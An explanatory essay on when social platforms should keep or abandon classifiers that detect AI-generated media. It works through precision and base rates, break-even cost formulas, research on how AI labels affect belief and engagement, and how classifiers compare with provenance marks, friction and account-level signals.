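# When platforms should abandon classifier-based filtering of synthetic media for other defenses

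## Classifiers, thresholds and the alternatives

Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered. Social networks and video sites carry a lot of it, and most of it breaks no rules. Harmful examples include a faked recording of a politician, a cloned voice used in a scam, and low-quality filler posted in such volume that it crowds out other content. A platform has to find this harmful material before it can label, limit or remove it.

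A classifier, also called a detector, is a model that scores how likely a finished item is to be synthetic. It needs no help from whoever made the item, which is useful because the people a platform most wants to catch will not cooperate. But classifiers flag genuine work, miss synthetic work, and need regular retraining as the material changes. Platforms therefore run other defenses beside them or in their place. Whether a given classifier is still worth running depends on how the platform uses it and on what those other defenses could do instead.

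### The path of one upload

Suppose someone uploads a forty-second AI-generated clip of a tornado that never happened approaching a real city. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, the site's instructions to creators, lists nearly this exact case among the things an uploader must disclose. So the first evidence the platform can get is the uploader's answer to a yes-or-no question. A yes would put a label on the video and settle the matter, but this uploader leaves the question blank.

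The platform's software then looks for a signed record inside the file. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Records that follow it are called Content Credentials. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft technical report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes three steps for checking one. First, the software confirms that the file contains a signed record, called the "manifest". Second, it checks that the signature belongs to someone on a list of trusted signers. Third, it computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if the file changes, and compares it with the hash in the manifest. If all three steps succeed, the software can stop checking.

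If the manifest is missing, the software can look for a watermark, a signal that the generator hid in the picture or sound. Google's SynthID is one, and unlike a manifest it survives a screenshot. A watermark may hold only a reference number that leads to a stored copy of the manifest. But the software needs the matching decoder to read it. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) announced a watermark that only TikTok can read, so it helps only when a clip is uploaded to TikTok again.

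The tornado clip has neither mark. The uploader may have filmed a screen, or the footage may have come from an open-source model that doesn't add marks. The platform then turns to its classifier. This is roughly the role Young and colleagues give classifiers, as a last resort when a file has slipped past the other checks and as the main defense against people who use open-source or custom-built models. Suppose the classifier returns 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1.

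The classifier only produces the score. The platform chooses the threshold, say 0.9, above which it flags an upload, and what a flag triggers. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes the same division, in which one model makes a prediction about a post and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. Here the platform adds a label and notifies the uploader, who can object.

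YouTube gives automatic detection less weight than other evidence that a video is synthetic. A creator who thinks an automatic label is wrong can usually remove it by changing the disclosure setting, but not if the label rests on C2PA metadata, the use of YouTube's own AI tools, or a manual review. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since September 1, 2025, put a similar ranking into law. Platforms must tell viewers that a file is synthetic if its metadata mark it as such, that it may be synthetic if only the uploader has declared it, and that it is "suspected" to be synthetic if the platform has found traces of AI generation on its own.

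Not every platform runs every step. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, complained in May that the standard AI label on Meta's videos depended on uploaders disclosing their use of AI or on someone escalating the case to Meta's policy staff. Pinterest's *Introducing Gen AI Labels* (2025) describes a fuller process for images, with a metadata check, classifiers for images that carry no obvious marker, and an appeals system for people who think a label is wrong.

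Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that a platform concedes an error when it reverses a removal on appeal using the original evidence, so counting these reversals gives a minimum number of wrongful removals. The actual number may be higher because many people never appeal.

### Why a score is a guess

Developers train a classifier on examples labeled genuine or synthetic, adjusting the model's internal numbers until the synthetic examples score high and the genuine ones low. The model then scores each new item by the patterns it shares with either group, without access to how the item was made. A clip from a generator newer than the training data may therefore score low, and a genuine clip may score high if the phone that shot it smoothed and sharpened the picture. Human writing can also share patterns with AI text. The Reuters Institute, a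 journalism research center at Oxford, notes that the phrases readers take for signs of AI became common in AI output partly because they were common in the human writing the models learned from.

Watermarks and signed manifests are deliberately added to files for software to read. A successful reading is strong evidence of a file's origin, but a failed one is weak evidence because most files never had a mark and many others have lost theirs.

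Accurate provenance records can still mislead. In one attack that Young and colleagues describe, someone uses an AI editor to change a trivial patch of a real photograph. The editor correctly signs the result as AI-modified, and a site that displays only an "AI" label then discredits a real photograph.

### Counting the errors

A platform rarely wants to act on every synthetic item. YouTube asks for no disclosure when the video shows someone riding a unicorn through a fantasy world, or when the creator has applied a beauty filter. The items a policy does cover are its targets. Suppose 1,000 posts arrive, 50 of them targets, and the platform runs its classifier at a fixed threshold:

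| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Other posts | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

In this table, the base rate, π, is the share of all posts that are targets (50 of 1,000, or 5%). The true-positive rate, t, is the share of targets that the classifier flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The false-positive rate, f, is the share of other posts that it flags (19 of 950, or 2%). Precision, p, is the share of flagged posts that are targets (40 of 59, or about 68%).

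It is easy to mix up the last two. A false-positive rate of 2% sounds harmless, yet nearly a third of the flags in the table land on posts the policy does not cover. The 2% is a share of the 950 other posts, which are numerous, and the third is a share of the 59 flags, which are not. The formula that connects them is

p = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

and the base rate does much of the work in it. Keep the same classifier and the same threshold, but let only 5 of the 1,000 posts be targets. The classifier now flags 4 targets and about 20 other posts, and precision drops to about 17%. The model is no worse than before; there is just less for it to find. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, work done at Pinterest, give a starker case. If one item in a thousand violates the policy, a false-positive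 rate of just 0.1% is enough to make about half of all detections false.

For this reason a score of 0.93 does not mean that the tornado clip has a 93% chance of being synthetic, and a vendor's accuracy figure does not give a platform its precision. The platform has to measure that on its own posts. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains the usual method, in which reviewers sample the items Meta has acted on and judge how many broke the rules. A precision of 98% to 99% would leave 100 to 200 wrong actions in every 10,000. Because the sample contains only items Meta acted on, it does not measure what the system missed.

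A higher threshold flags fewer genuine posts but misses more targets. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) describes systems that use two thresholds, for example removing anything that scores above 0.99 and sending anything between 0.8 and 0.99 to a human. The precision an action needs to break even depends on how much harm it prevents when correct and how much it causes when wrong.

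### Three alternatives

Provenance is a record attached to a file that shows how it was made, such as a C2PA manifest; watermarks serve a similar purpose but are embedded in the content itself. Both depend on the makers of cameras, editors and generators choosing to add them, and manifests are easy to lose. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, reports that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere stripped the metadata many services rely on. A valid manifest also does not prove that a picture is honest, because somebody can photograph an AI image with a camera that signs its pictures, and the result will carry a correct record of a real photograph. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the C2PA standard, adds that the standard's file check skips some parts of the file, so changes there can go unnoticed. Both defenses also depend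 on platforms reading the marks that do arrive, and audits such as Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* have found platforms' labeling patchy.

Friction is any cost, delay or limit on posting or sharing that applies whether or not the item is synthetic, such as a cap on daily uploads, a waiting period for new accounts or a small fee. According to the Reuters Institute, ProudlyHuman, a company that certifies work as human-made, makes applicants verify an email address and a phone number, pass an automated test for bots, and pay before it examines anything. None of those hurdles requires anyone to tell synthetic from genuine, so better generators do not weaken them. They discourage bulk posting, because a charge that an illustrator barely notices adds up quickly for someone posting ten thousand clips. But a person with one damaging fake to spread will pay the charge,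 and honest users have to pay it too.

Account-level signals include an account's age, its posting rate, whether it acts in coordination with other accounts, and whether its owner has paid a fee or verified their identity. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives the example of impersonation, where Meta's systems weigh profile details and posting patterns instead of just matching names. An account that posts a new eyewitness video from a different continent every hour is suspect even if each video looks real. This approach is weak against a new account with a single clip, because the evidence builds up over many posts. Mistakes also do more harm, since a person can lose a whole account instead of one post. At Meta, people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

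A platform can combine these defenses with a classifier and with one another, so the useful measure of each is what it adds to the defenses already running.

### The five jobs of a classifier

A platform can use the same classifier to remove flagged items, demote them (show them to fewer people), label them, or sort them for human review, or it can use the scores to estimate how much synthetic material its users see. Whether to abandon the classifier is a separate question for each use, because the same error does far more harm in some uses than in others. A platform that deleted all 59 posts flagged in the table would wrongly delete 19. Reviewers who looked at those 59 posts first would find 40 of the 50 targets, whereas a random 59 posts would contain about three.

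Removal leaves the least room for error, and automation multiplies any mistake. Meta's *How technology detects violations* reports that the company removes millions of posts and accounts a day, most of them automatically. One day in March 2021, according to TSPA, Twitter suspended users for up to twelve hours because they had tweeted the word "Memphis". Platforms seldom ban media merely for being synthetic, so even a perfect detector would only partly settle whether to remove an item. Someone would still have to judge whether a tornado clip deceives people or is a trailer for a disaster film.

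Demotion is gentler but harder to check, because creators may never learn that their post was demoted and so may never appeal. Some platforms let viewers make part of the choice. Pinterest announced a "see fewer" option for AI images in certain categories, and TikTok announced a control over how much AI content appears in the feed. With these controls, an illustrator whose work the classifier wrongly flags loses mainly the viewers who asked for less AI content.

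Labelling leaves the post up. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, which announced automatic detection from May 2026, states that a label alone does not change how the site recommends a video or whether the video can earn money. A wrong label still marks real footage as fake, or an artist's own work as machine-made. 404 Media's *Pinterest Is Drowning in a Sea of AI Slop and Auto-Moderation* reports complaints from users whose images are repeatedly tagged "AI modified" and who have to appeal each time.

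When a classifier sorts content for human review, people still make some or all of the decisions. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation tools, distinguishes a setup in which a moderator decides with the score as a guide from one in which people see only the items near the threshold. The second is cheaper but relies on the classifier for everything that scores clearly high or low. Sorting also sets the order of review. Meta says it ranks its review queue so that the most potentially harmful content comes first.

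Measuring prevalence needs no verdict on any single post. Dobi and colleagues use their models' risk scores only to choose which items to examine, drawing more heavily on high-scoring ones and then reweighting the sample so that the estimate is not skewed. A separate language model labels the chosen items, and its errors can be subtracted if the platform knows their rates. The measured share of positives is tπ + f(1 − π), which rearranges to

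π = (measured share − f) / (t − f)

In the example of 1,000 posts, the classifier flagged 59, or 5.9%. Subtracting the 2% false-positive rate leaves 3.9%, and dividing that by 0.78 gives the true base rate of 5%. So a classifier that is wrong about a third of the posts it flags can still yield the right total. Mantzarlis made a related point to the Reuters Institute, that text detectors can give a good picture of thousands of articles but are worrying when used to judge any one of them. The correction is only as accurate as the values of t and f, so a platform has to keep checking them against fresh human-labelled samples.

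## Deciding what a flag will do and what it is worth

A classifier's score is evidence of how an item was made, but most platform rules concern what an item does to people. Suppose 95 of every 100 items a detector flags are synthetic, and one synthetic item in ten breaks a rule. If harmful and harmless synthetic items score alike, a platform that deletes everything flagged will delete nine or ten rule-breaking items per hundred and about ninety that broke no rule. A perfect detector would raise the number of rule-breaking items deleted only to ten. So the platform has to name the harm first, then work out whether knowing an item's origin would be enough to decide what to do about it.

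### Four harms

A famous actor appears in an advert for a trading app that keeps people's deposits. To judge the advert, the platform needs to know whether the actor agreed to it and whether the app is honest. Knowing whether AI made the footage doesn't settle the matter, because actors can license digital doubles to legitimate companies and scammers can recut real interviews. A rule against fraud and impersonation depends on consent and honesty, so better generators don't make it obsolete. Origin is still a useful clue. A synthetic endorsement that the actor's agent has never heard of is almost certainly a scam, so a flag is a good reason to hold the advert for a reviewer.

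No detector can tell from the pixels whether the person shown in a sexual deepfake consented to it. A fabricated video and a genuine one leaked by a former partner both violate the person shown, and a ban on intimate images posted without consent covers both. The person shown is often the best source of evidence about consent. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* reports that since May 2026 any adult, no longer just public figures, can ask YouTube to remove AI-generated content that uses their face. But victims can only complain about videos they know about.

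Mass-produced videos do harm through their volume. Origin is a better clue here, since AI makes that volume easy to produce, but it is still a poor way to tell uploaders apart. A filter based on origin would catch a filmmaker who spent a month on one AI short and miss a channel that restitches stolen human footage all day. A spam rule about repetition and reuse gets both cases right. Some viewers, however, don't want AI videos no matter how good they are, and a "see fewer" control that runs on a classifier addresses that objection directly.

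Retouched photographs are the hardest to categorize. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, cite European Commission guidelines from July 2026, under which cropping and color adjustment do not make a photo AI-manipulated, but removing an object or modifying a face can. A platform therefore needs to know what the edit changed, which a single score for the whole image doesn't show. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI use in social media feeds, notes how little research connects a disclosure to the altered part of a picture. Meta had this problem when it put AI labels on real photographs. The relevant clause of the EU's Digital Services Act avoids it by ignoring technique. As Rijsbosch and colleagues read the clause, it covers a composite made in Photoshop as well as one made with AI, provided that the image falsely appears authentic.

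That last condition covers cases where a post is misleading mainly because of its origin. If someone posts a generated video of a tornado as real footage, its origin proves that the claim is false. A label suits this case because it gives viewers the fact they lack, which is that the video was generated.

### Pricing an action

The benefit of a correct flag, B, is the harm that acting on it averts. A rough estimate is

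B = V × h × r

where V is the number of views still to come, h is the average harm per view, and r is the share of that harm the action removes.

For removal, r is close to 1 on the platform itself, though copies may circulate elsewhere, so the benefit depends mostly on V. An advert that a reviewer stops before it runs still has its whole audience ahead of it, but a viral clip that the platform deletes in its second week may have almost none left. This matters in practice because the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues identified among posts on politics, war, disasters and similar topics had already reached a median of 160,000 views. For demotion, r is the share of views the platform cuts. For human review, B is multiplied by the chance that the reviewer agrees and acts, and the reviewer's time is subtracted from the total. A flag used only to estimate prevalence averts nothing directly,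 so its value depends on how much the estimate improves decisions.

For labels, r has to come from experiments.

### What labels do to belief and sharing

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans one social media post each, with or without a label. Each post had an image that fact-checkers had found to be both AI-generated and misleading. Across all the labels, belief in the post's claim fell by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and researchers usually call a shift of 0.2 small.) Wording made some difference, with "AI-generated" lowering belief by 0.14 and "Manipulated" by 0.27 in the first experiment.

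The plain "AI-generated" label, the closest to what platforms use, had small, statistically insignificant effects on people's stated willingness to share in both experiments (−0.04 and −0.07). Labels that mentioned manipulation or falsehood did better in the first experiment.

Every image in that study was misleading, so any added suspicion counted as a success. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, avoided this problem by pairing both true and false claims with both human-made and AI-generated images, then asking 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge the claims. When a false claim came with an AI image, people rejected it 84.9% of the time if the image was labeled and 82.1% if it was not. The label therefore reduced errors from 17.9% to 15.1%, or by about a sixth.

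A blunter warning has a larger effect. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a deepfake of a fictional official confessing to a bribe. In their second experiment, 86.5% of viewers who had no warning judged him guilty based on the video, compared with 47.1% of those told that this particular video was a deepfake. In a control group, where noise covered the confession, the figure was 10.4%. The warning removed about half of the video's influence, though this estimate is approximate because the groups had only 34 to 48 people each and the official was invented. Many of the people who accepted that the video was fake still judged him guilty because of it.

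For a harm that works through false belief, r seems to lie between a sixth and a half. It is probably near the bottom of that range for a small platform label, since some of Wittenberg and colleagues' respondents admitted overlooking the label they were shown. It may be lower still for harm to the person depicted. PsyPost describes research in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but didn't repair the politicians' reputations, although the bad feeling toward them had largely faded within a week. A label on a sexual deepfake averts almost none of the harm, because the injury doesn't depend on anyone thinking it is real.

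Several studies found that AI labels had no effect on important outcomes such as persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for a policy. The arguments shifted support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and telling readers that an AI wrote them changed that shift by 0.11 points compared with no label (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label also did not change how accurate readers judged the arguments to be or whether they intended to share them, even though more than nine in ten people believed what they were told about the author. *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* (Liu and Lu, 2026) found that labels made AI videos seem less authentic to 617 participants but had no direct effect on trust.

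One plausible reason for the gap is that people can weigh an argument without knowing who wrote it, while a picture of an event is useful as evidence only if someone was there to take it. This can't fully explain the gap, though. *It Works When It Works*, a pair of experiments on political images, found that labels changed people's beliefs about how an image was made but not whether they thought it was true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels lowered the perceived accuracy of text in a representative sample of UK adults.

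### True posts under a label

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. Their overall ability to tell true claims from false ones fell from 0.47 to 0.41, on a scale where zero means guessing. The difference is small and only just significant, but if labels worked by making people think harder, that ability should have improved. The pattern suggests that people instead took the label as a verdict on the claim. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 respondents, likewise found that labels reduced belief in political news posts, and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

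The Debrief describes a study in the *Journal of Science Communication* in which AI labels on science posts lowered trust in correct information and raised the credibility of misinformation among more than 400 people. The finding about misinformation needs replication because the sample was fairly small and most other studies find that labels lower belief in false posts.

Labels also reduce engagement with honest creators' posts. Carney et al. found this using TikTok data from after the platform introduced its disclosure policy (1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says in *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*) and eight preregistered experiments. Viewers felt less connected to the creator, partly because they assumed less effort; doubt about quality was not the cause. This seems at odds with Wittenberg and colleagues' result for sharing, but the two may not conflict,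 because Carney et al. measured behavior and Wittenberg and colleagues measured stated intentions. Together, they suggest that a plain AI label may do little to stop a misleading image while reducing the response to a harmless one.

For the retouched photograph, the degree of AI use matters. *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* compared Instagram content that people were told was human-made, AI-enhanced or AI-generated, in experiments with 325 and 371 participants. According to Copenhagen Business School, engagement fell substantially for fully generated content and significantly less for enhanced content. A platform whose only label is "AI" imposes the larger penalty on both. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 US adults rated AI headshots above professional photos of the same people, but rated pictures lower when told that AI had made them,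 even though the headshots were harmless.

### The implied truth effect

A label also changes how people see the posts around it. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues ran experiments that attached fact-checkers' warnings to some false headlines and left others unlabelled. The warnings reduced belief in the headlines that carried them, but readers gave the unlabelled ones more credit, apparently because they assumed somebody had checked them. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, convert the result of the first experiment to a scale from 0 to 1. A warning lowered belief by 0.032, and the absence of one raised it by 0.011, about a third as much. In the 2020 experiments, adding a "Verified" label to true headlines removed the effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that telling participants how the labelling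 works does not remove it.

Pawelczyk and colleagues then tested whether AI labels do the same. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half of them with AI images, and in two of three groups they labelled three of the six AI images. A label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by 0.27 or 0.28 standard deviations, depending on its wording. The perceived authenticity of unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations. This increase was significant for real photographs, where it is welcome, but smaller and not significant for unlabelled AI images, where it would do harm. They caution that the study was too small to distinguish the two effects.

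The other recent tests had mixed results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that partial labelling raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled content. *It Works When It Works* found a total effect near zero. Its explanation is that seeing labels made unlabelled synthetic images look more authentic but also made people warier of everything, and the two effects roughly canceled out. If that is right, the net effect could shift in either direction as people get used to labels.

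Poor coverage alone doesn't look like a sufficient reason to stop labelling. Rijsbosch and colleagues found platform-applied labels on only 33% of the deepfakes in their sample. If Pawelczyk and colleagues' estimates are right, a label lowers a fake's credibility by about 0.09 on a 0-to-1 scale, while each unlabelled image gains 0.019. With one fake in three labelled, the labelled one loses 0.09 and the other two gain 0.04 between them, so fakes as a group still lose credibility. They would break even if the platform labelled about 17% of them. The experiment labelled half, so applying its numbers to a much lower share is a guess.

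In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, the presence of labels made people more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images. A better detector can't fix this, because even a perfect classifier would correctly leave an old flood photograph with a new, false caption unlabelled.

### Matching the action to the harm

A platform can undo an action more easily than its effects. It can restore a demoted video, but not the audience the video lost in its first week. It can remove a label, but people who saw the label may keep their doubts. Clark and Lewandowsky also put their deepfake warning on a real confession, and the share of participants who relied on the confession fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. Inaction can also have irreversible effects, most clearly when copies of an intimate image spread. The table adds the invented event to the four harms.

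| Harm | Action that fits | Benefit of a correct flag | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud advert with a celebrity's face | Hold for review, then remove under fraud and impersonation rules | High before the advert runs, low afterward | An honest advertiser can run the advert later; victims may never recover their money |
| Sexual deepfake | Remove under a consent rule, on a complaint or after review | High, but falls as copies spread; a label averts almost nothing | The platform can restore a post but can't recall copies |
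| Mass-produced low-quality videos | Demote under a spam rule, or let viewers opt out | Tiny per video, large across an account | The platform can restore reach, but not the views already lost |
| Photograph retouched with an AI tool | Usually none; a label if the edit changes what the photo shows | Near zero for cosmetic edits | A label comes off easily, but early viewers may keep their doubts |
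| Invented event posted as real footage | Label, and demote if it spreads | Roughly a sixth to a half of the false belief among later viewers | As for the photograph; demotion also costs views |

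## Calculating whether the classifier pays

A platform can work out whether a classifier is worth running from the classifier's error rates and three amounts: the harm a correct flag averts, B; the harm a wrong flag does, C, to the person who posted a genuine item and to viewers who then doubt it; and the small cost of scanning an upload, k, which applies whether or not the upload is flagged.

### The break-even rule

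Pick one upload at random. With probability π it is a target, in which case the classifier flags it with probability t and averts B. With probability 1 − π it is something else, in which case the classifier flags it with probability f and does C. On average, scanning one upload is therefore worth

πtB − (1 − π)fC − k

compared with having no classifier. Uploads that the classifier leaves alone count as zero, because the platform would have left them alone anyway. It is tempting to subtract B for every missed target as well, but that counts the same harm twice. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, found this kind of mistake in a well-known set of bank loan data. Its cost table charged the bank for turning away a good customer but not for turning away a bad one, although the bank keeps the same cash either way. On a platform, the double count would make the classifier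 look better than it is. When C equals B, it would lower the precision needed to break even from 50% to 33%.

Leave k aside for a moment and look only at the flags. A share p of them are correct, so the average flag is worth pB − (1 − p)C. That is positive when

p > p* = C / (B + C)

The break-even precision, p*, is 50% if a wrong action does as much harm (C) as a correct one averts (B), and 20% if it does a quarter as much. Only the ratio of C to B matters, so a platform doesn't need an absolute value for either. When p* is below 50%, acting on a post that is probably genuine can be right. Elkan gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

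Substituting the formula for precision and solving for t gives the lowest true-positive rate at which the classifier can work:

t_min = [p*/(1 − p*)] · [(1 − π)/π] · f

The first bracket is just C/B. The second is the number of other items for every target, which is enormous when targets are rare.

The condition changes if a person checks each flag before anything happens. Suppose the reviewer never makes a mistake and each review costs r. Wrong flags then harm no user and cost only the reviewer's time, so a flag is worth pB − r, and review pays when

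p > r/B

### Ten million uploads a day

Suppose a platform receives 10 million uploads a day, of which 0.5% are targets. That makes 50,000 targets and 9,950,000 other items. With t = 80% and f = 1%, the classifier flags 40,000 targets and 99,500 other items, so its precision is 29%.

Removal needs a precision of 50% if a wrong removal does as much harm as a correct one prevents, and labelling needs 20% if a wrong label does a quarter of the harm that a correct one prevents. B differs between the two cases because a label prevents less harm than a removal.

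| Classifier | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Removal | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 80%, f = 1% | 40,000 | 99,500 | 29% | Fails | Passes |
| t = 80%, f = 0.1% | 40,000 | 9,950 | 80% | Passes | Passes |
| t = 40%, f = 1% | 20,000 | 99,500 | 17% | Fails | Fails |

The last row follows from the formula for t_min. For the label, t_min is ¼ × 199 × 1%, or just under 50%, so a classifier whose detection rate drops to 40% is no longer worth using. For removal, t_min is 199%, so even a classifier that caught every target would not justify automatic removal. At this base rate, only a lower false-positive rate f would help, and money spent on catching more targets would be wasted.

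Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion about intrusion-detection software. In the paper's example, a small computer network produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. If the software caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% would lower that share only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rose to one in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real even with perfect detection. Axelsson thought, but did not show, that staff would learn to ignore alarms that were so often false. Moderators who see five genuine posts for every two targets could well react the same way.

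Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still differ in whether they are worth using. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI-image detector with an ensemble that combined it with others. On 2,000 pictures of faces, half real and half synthetic, both were right 94.7% of the time. But the ensemble wrongly flagged 66 of the 1,000 real faces, and the single detector only seven. If 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of the single detector's flags would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's. In every 10,000 uploads, the ensemble would catch about six more synthetic images but wrongly flag 584 more real ones. It would be the better choice only if a wrong flag did no more than about a hundredth of the harm that a correct flag prevented. The faces came from an older kind of generator, and the real and synthetic files had been compressed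 differently, so the error rates may not carry over to current images.

### Finding the best threshold first

The 29% precision is an average over all flags, and high-scoring flags are usually better than low-scoring ones. If the platform raises the threshold so that f falls to 0.1% and t falls to 50%, the classifier makes 25,000 correct flags and 9,950 wrong ones. Precision rises to 72%, and removal passes the test.

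Labelling also does better at the higher threshold, where its daily gain rises from 15,125B (40,000B − 99,500 × B/4) to about 22,500B. The higher threshold removes 104,550 flags, only 14% of which were correct, so labelling them caused a net loss even though labelling as a whole produced a net gain. The best threshold is the one at which the lowest-scoring flags have a p* chance of being correct, and a platform should judge a classifier at that threshold before abandoning it.

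To find that point, the platform has to know how likely one of its own uploads with a given score is to be a target. Suppose the tornado clip's score of 0.93 was an accurate probability on a test set in which half the items were targets. The odds that an item with that score is a target are about 13 to 1 in favor. In a stream with 199 other items for every target, the odds are 199 times lower, or about 15 to 1 against, which gives the clip about a 6% chance of being a target. Elkan proves the general version of this correction. It assumes that the proportion of targets has changed but that targets and other posts still look the same.

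Running costs matter less, though they can rule out a slow model. In their 2019 guide to judging medical tests, *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg suggest estimating such costs by asking how many people you would put through a perfect test to find one real case. If a platform would scan 10,000 uploads with a perfect classifier to find one target, the cost per upload, k, is B/10,000. Scanning 10 million uploads a day then costs 1,000B, well below the label's gain of 15,125B. But costs vary a lot between models. In the ensemble that Singh and colleagues tested, three components together took 4.2 seconds per image and the other two about 0.05, largely because a software fault forced the slow group onto an ordinary processor. At 10 million images a day, the slow group would occupy about 490 such machines around the clock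 and the fast pair five or six.

A classifier is useful only within a certain range of base rates. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, calculated this range for a detector whose missed intrusions cost 500 times as much as its false alarms. The best policy was to ignore every alarm if fewer than about seven sessions in 100 million were intrusions, and to treat every session as an intrusion if more than about seven in 1,000 were. The label in the example, with t = 80% and f = 1%, is worth using when targets make up between 0.3% and 55% of uploads. Below that range, there are too few targets to find. Above it, so many unflagged items are targets that labelling everything would be better. A whole platform is unlikely to reach 55%, but the uploads of a single spam network might.

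### What the other defenses leave behind

The calculation so far compares the classifier with doing nothing. A platform that already runs other defenses should credit the classifier only with the targets it catches that those defenses miss.

Suppose the same platform starts reading provenance marks, which catch half the targets, or 25,000 a day. The other 25,000 carry no mark, and many probably come from open-source or custom generators that the classifier handles less well. Say the classifier finds half of them. It still wrongly flags 99,500 of the 9,950,000 other items. Not counting targets the marks already caught, 12,500 of its 112,000 flags are correct, a precision of 11%. The label needs 20% to break even. The classifier gained 15,125B a day on its own, but now it loses 12,375B.

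The 50% detection rate for unmarked targets is a guess. If everyone had kept the same tools, a classifier with t = 80% would find at least 60% of them. But both figures are well below t_min, which is 99.5% with only 25,000 targets left.

The platform could easily miss this loss if it evaluates both defenses together. Combined, they catch 37,500 of 50,000 targets with a precision of 27%, which is above the break-even point, and they are worth 12,625B a day. But the provenance check alone would be worth 25,000B a day if it made no mistakes, and adding the classifier cancels about half of that. The loss shows up only when the platform counts the classifier's extra catches separately.

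The same thing happens with real detectors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used two detectors, open Pangram and Binoculars, to estimate how much of the web contains AI text. Each caught about 72% of the AI texts in a standard benchmark. Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages written before capable language models existed, and Binoculars wrongly flagged 3.0%. The two tended to catch the same AI texts, so adding Binoculars caught only 432 more of the 2,891 (15%). But their errors on human-written pages were practically independent, so nearly all of Binoculars' false alarms were on pages that Pangram had not flagged.

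Suppose 24% of pages contain AI text, roughly the share that Visokay and colleagues estimated for August 2026. With these error rates, 88% of Binoculars' flags would be correct if it ran alone, but only 62% of the flags it added to Pangram's would be. If 0.5% of pages were targets, those figures would fall to 11% and under 3%. These figures are approximate because the hit rates come from a benchmark and the false alarm rates from the web.

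A classifier that fails this comparison may still be worth keeping with different settings. *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) modeled a company that could install a firewall, an intrusion detector or both. With poor settings, installing both could be worse than installing either one, even when each was worth having alone. Choosing the settings jointly removed the conflict, and the best firewall setting was more permissive when the intrusion detector was also running. The equivalent for the classifier is a higher threshold. If f falls to 0.1% and the classifier still finds 30% of the unmarked targets, 7,500 of its 17,450 flags (43%) are correct, and labelling is worthwhile again.

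The platform can also run the classifier on fewer uploads. During a flood, for example, it might scan only the 200,000 videos that claim to show the flood. If 5% of those are targets and the classifier finds half of them at f = 1%, it correctly flags 5,000 videos and wrongly flags 1,900, for a precision of 72%.

### When to stop, job by job

A platform should stop using a classifier for a job when the flags it adds to those from other defenses do more harm than good at every acceptable threshold and for every group of uploads it could scan. The table applies this test to each job. Its last column uses the original example, with t = 80%, f = 1% and no other defense running. The figure for demotion assumes that a wrong demotion does half the harm a correct one prevents.

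| Job | Stop when | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Remove automatically | Precision of the added flags falls to C/(B + C) for removal, or f exceeds the platform's cap | Needs 50% and has 29%; stop, or raise the threshold |
| Demote | Precision falls to C/(B + C) for demotion | Needs 33%; stop, or raise the threshold |
| Label | Precision falls to C/(B + C) for a label | Needs 20%; continue unless t drops below 50% |
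| Sort for human review | Precision falls to r/B, or reviewers have a better queue | Continue if a review costs less than 29% of B |
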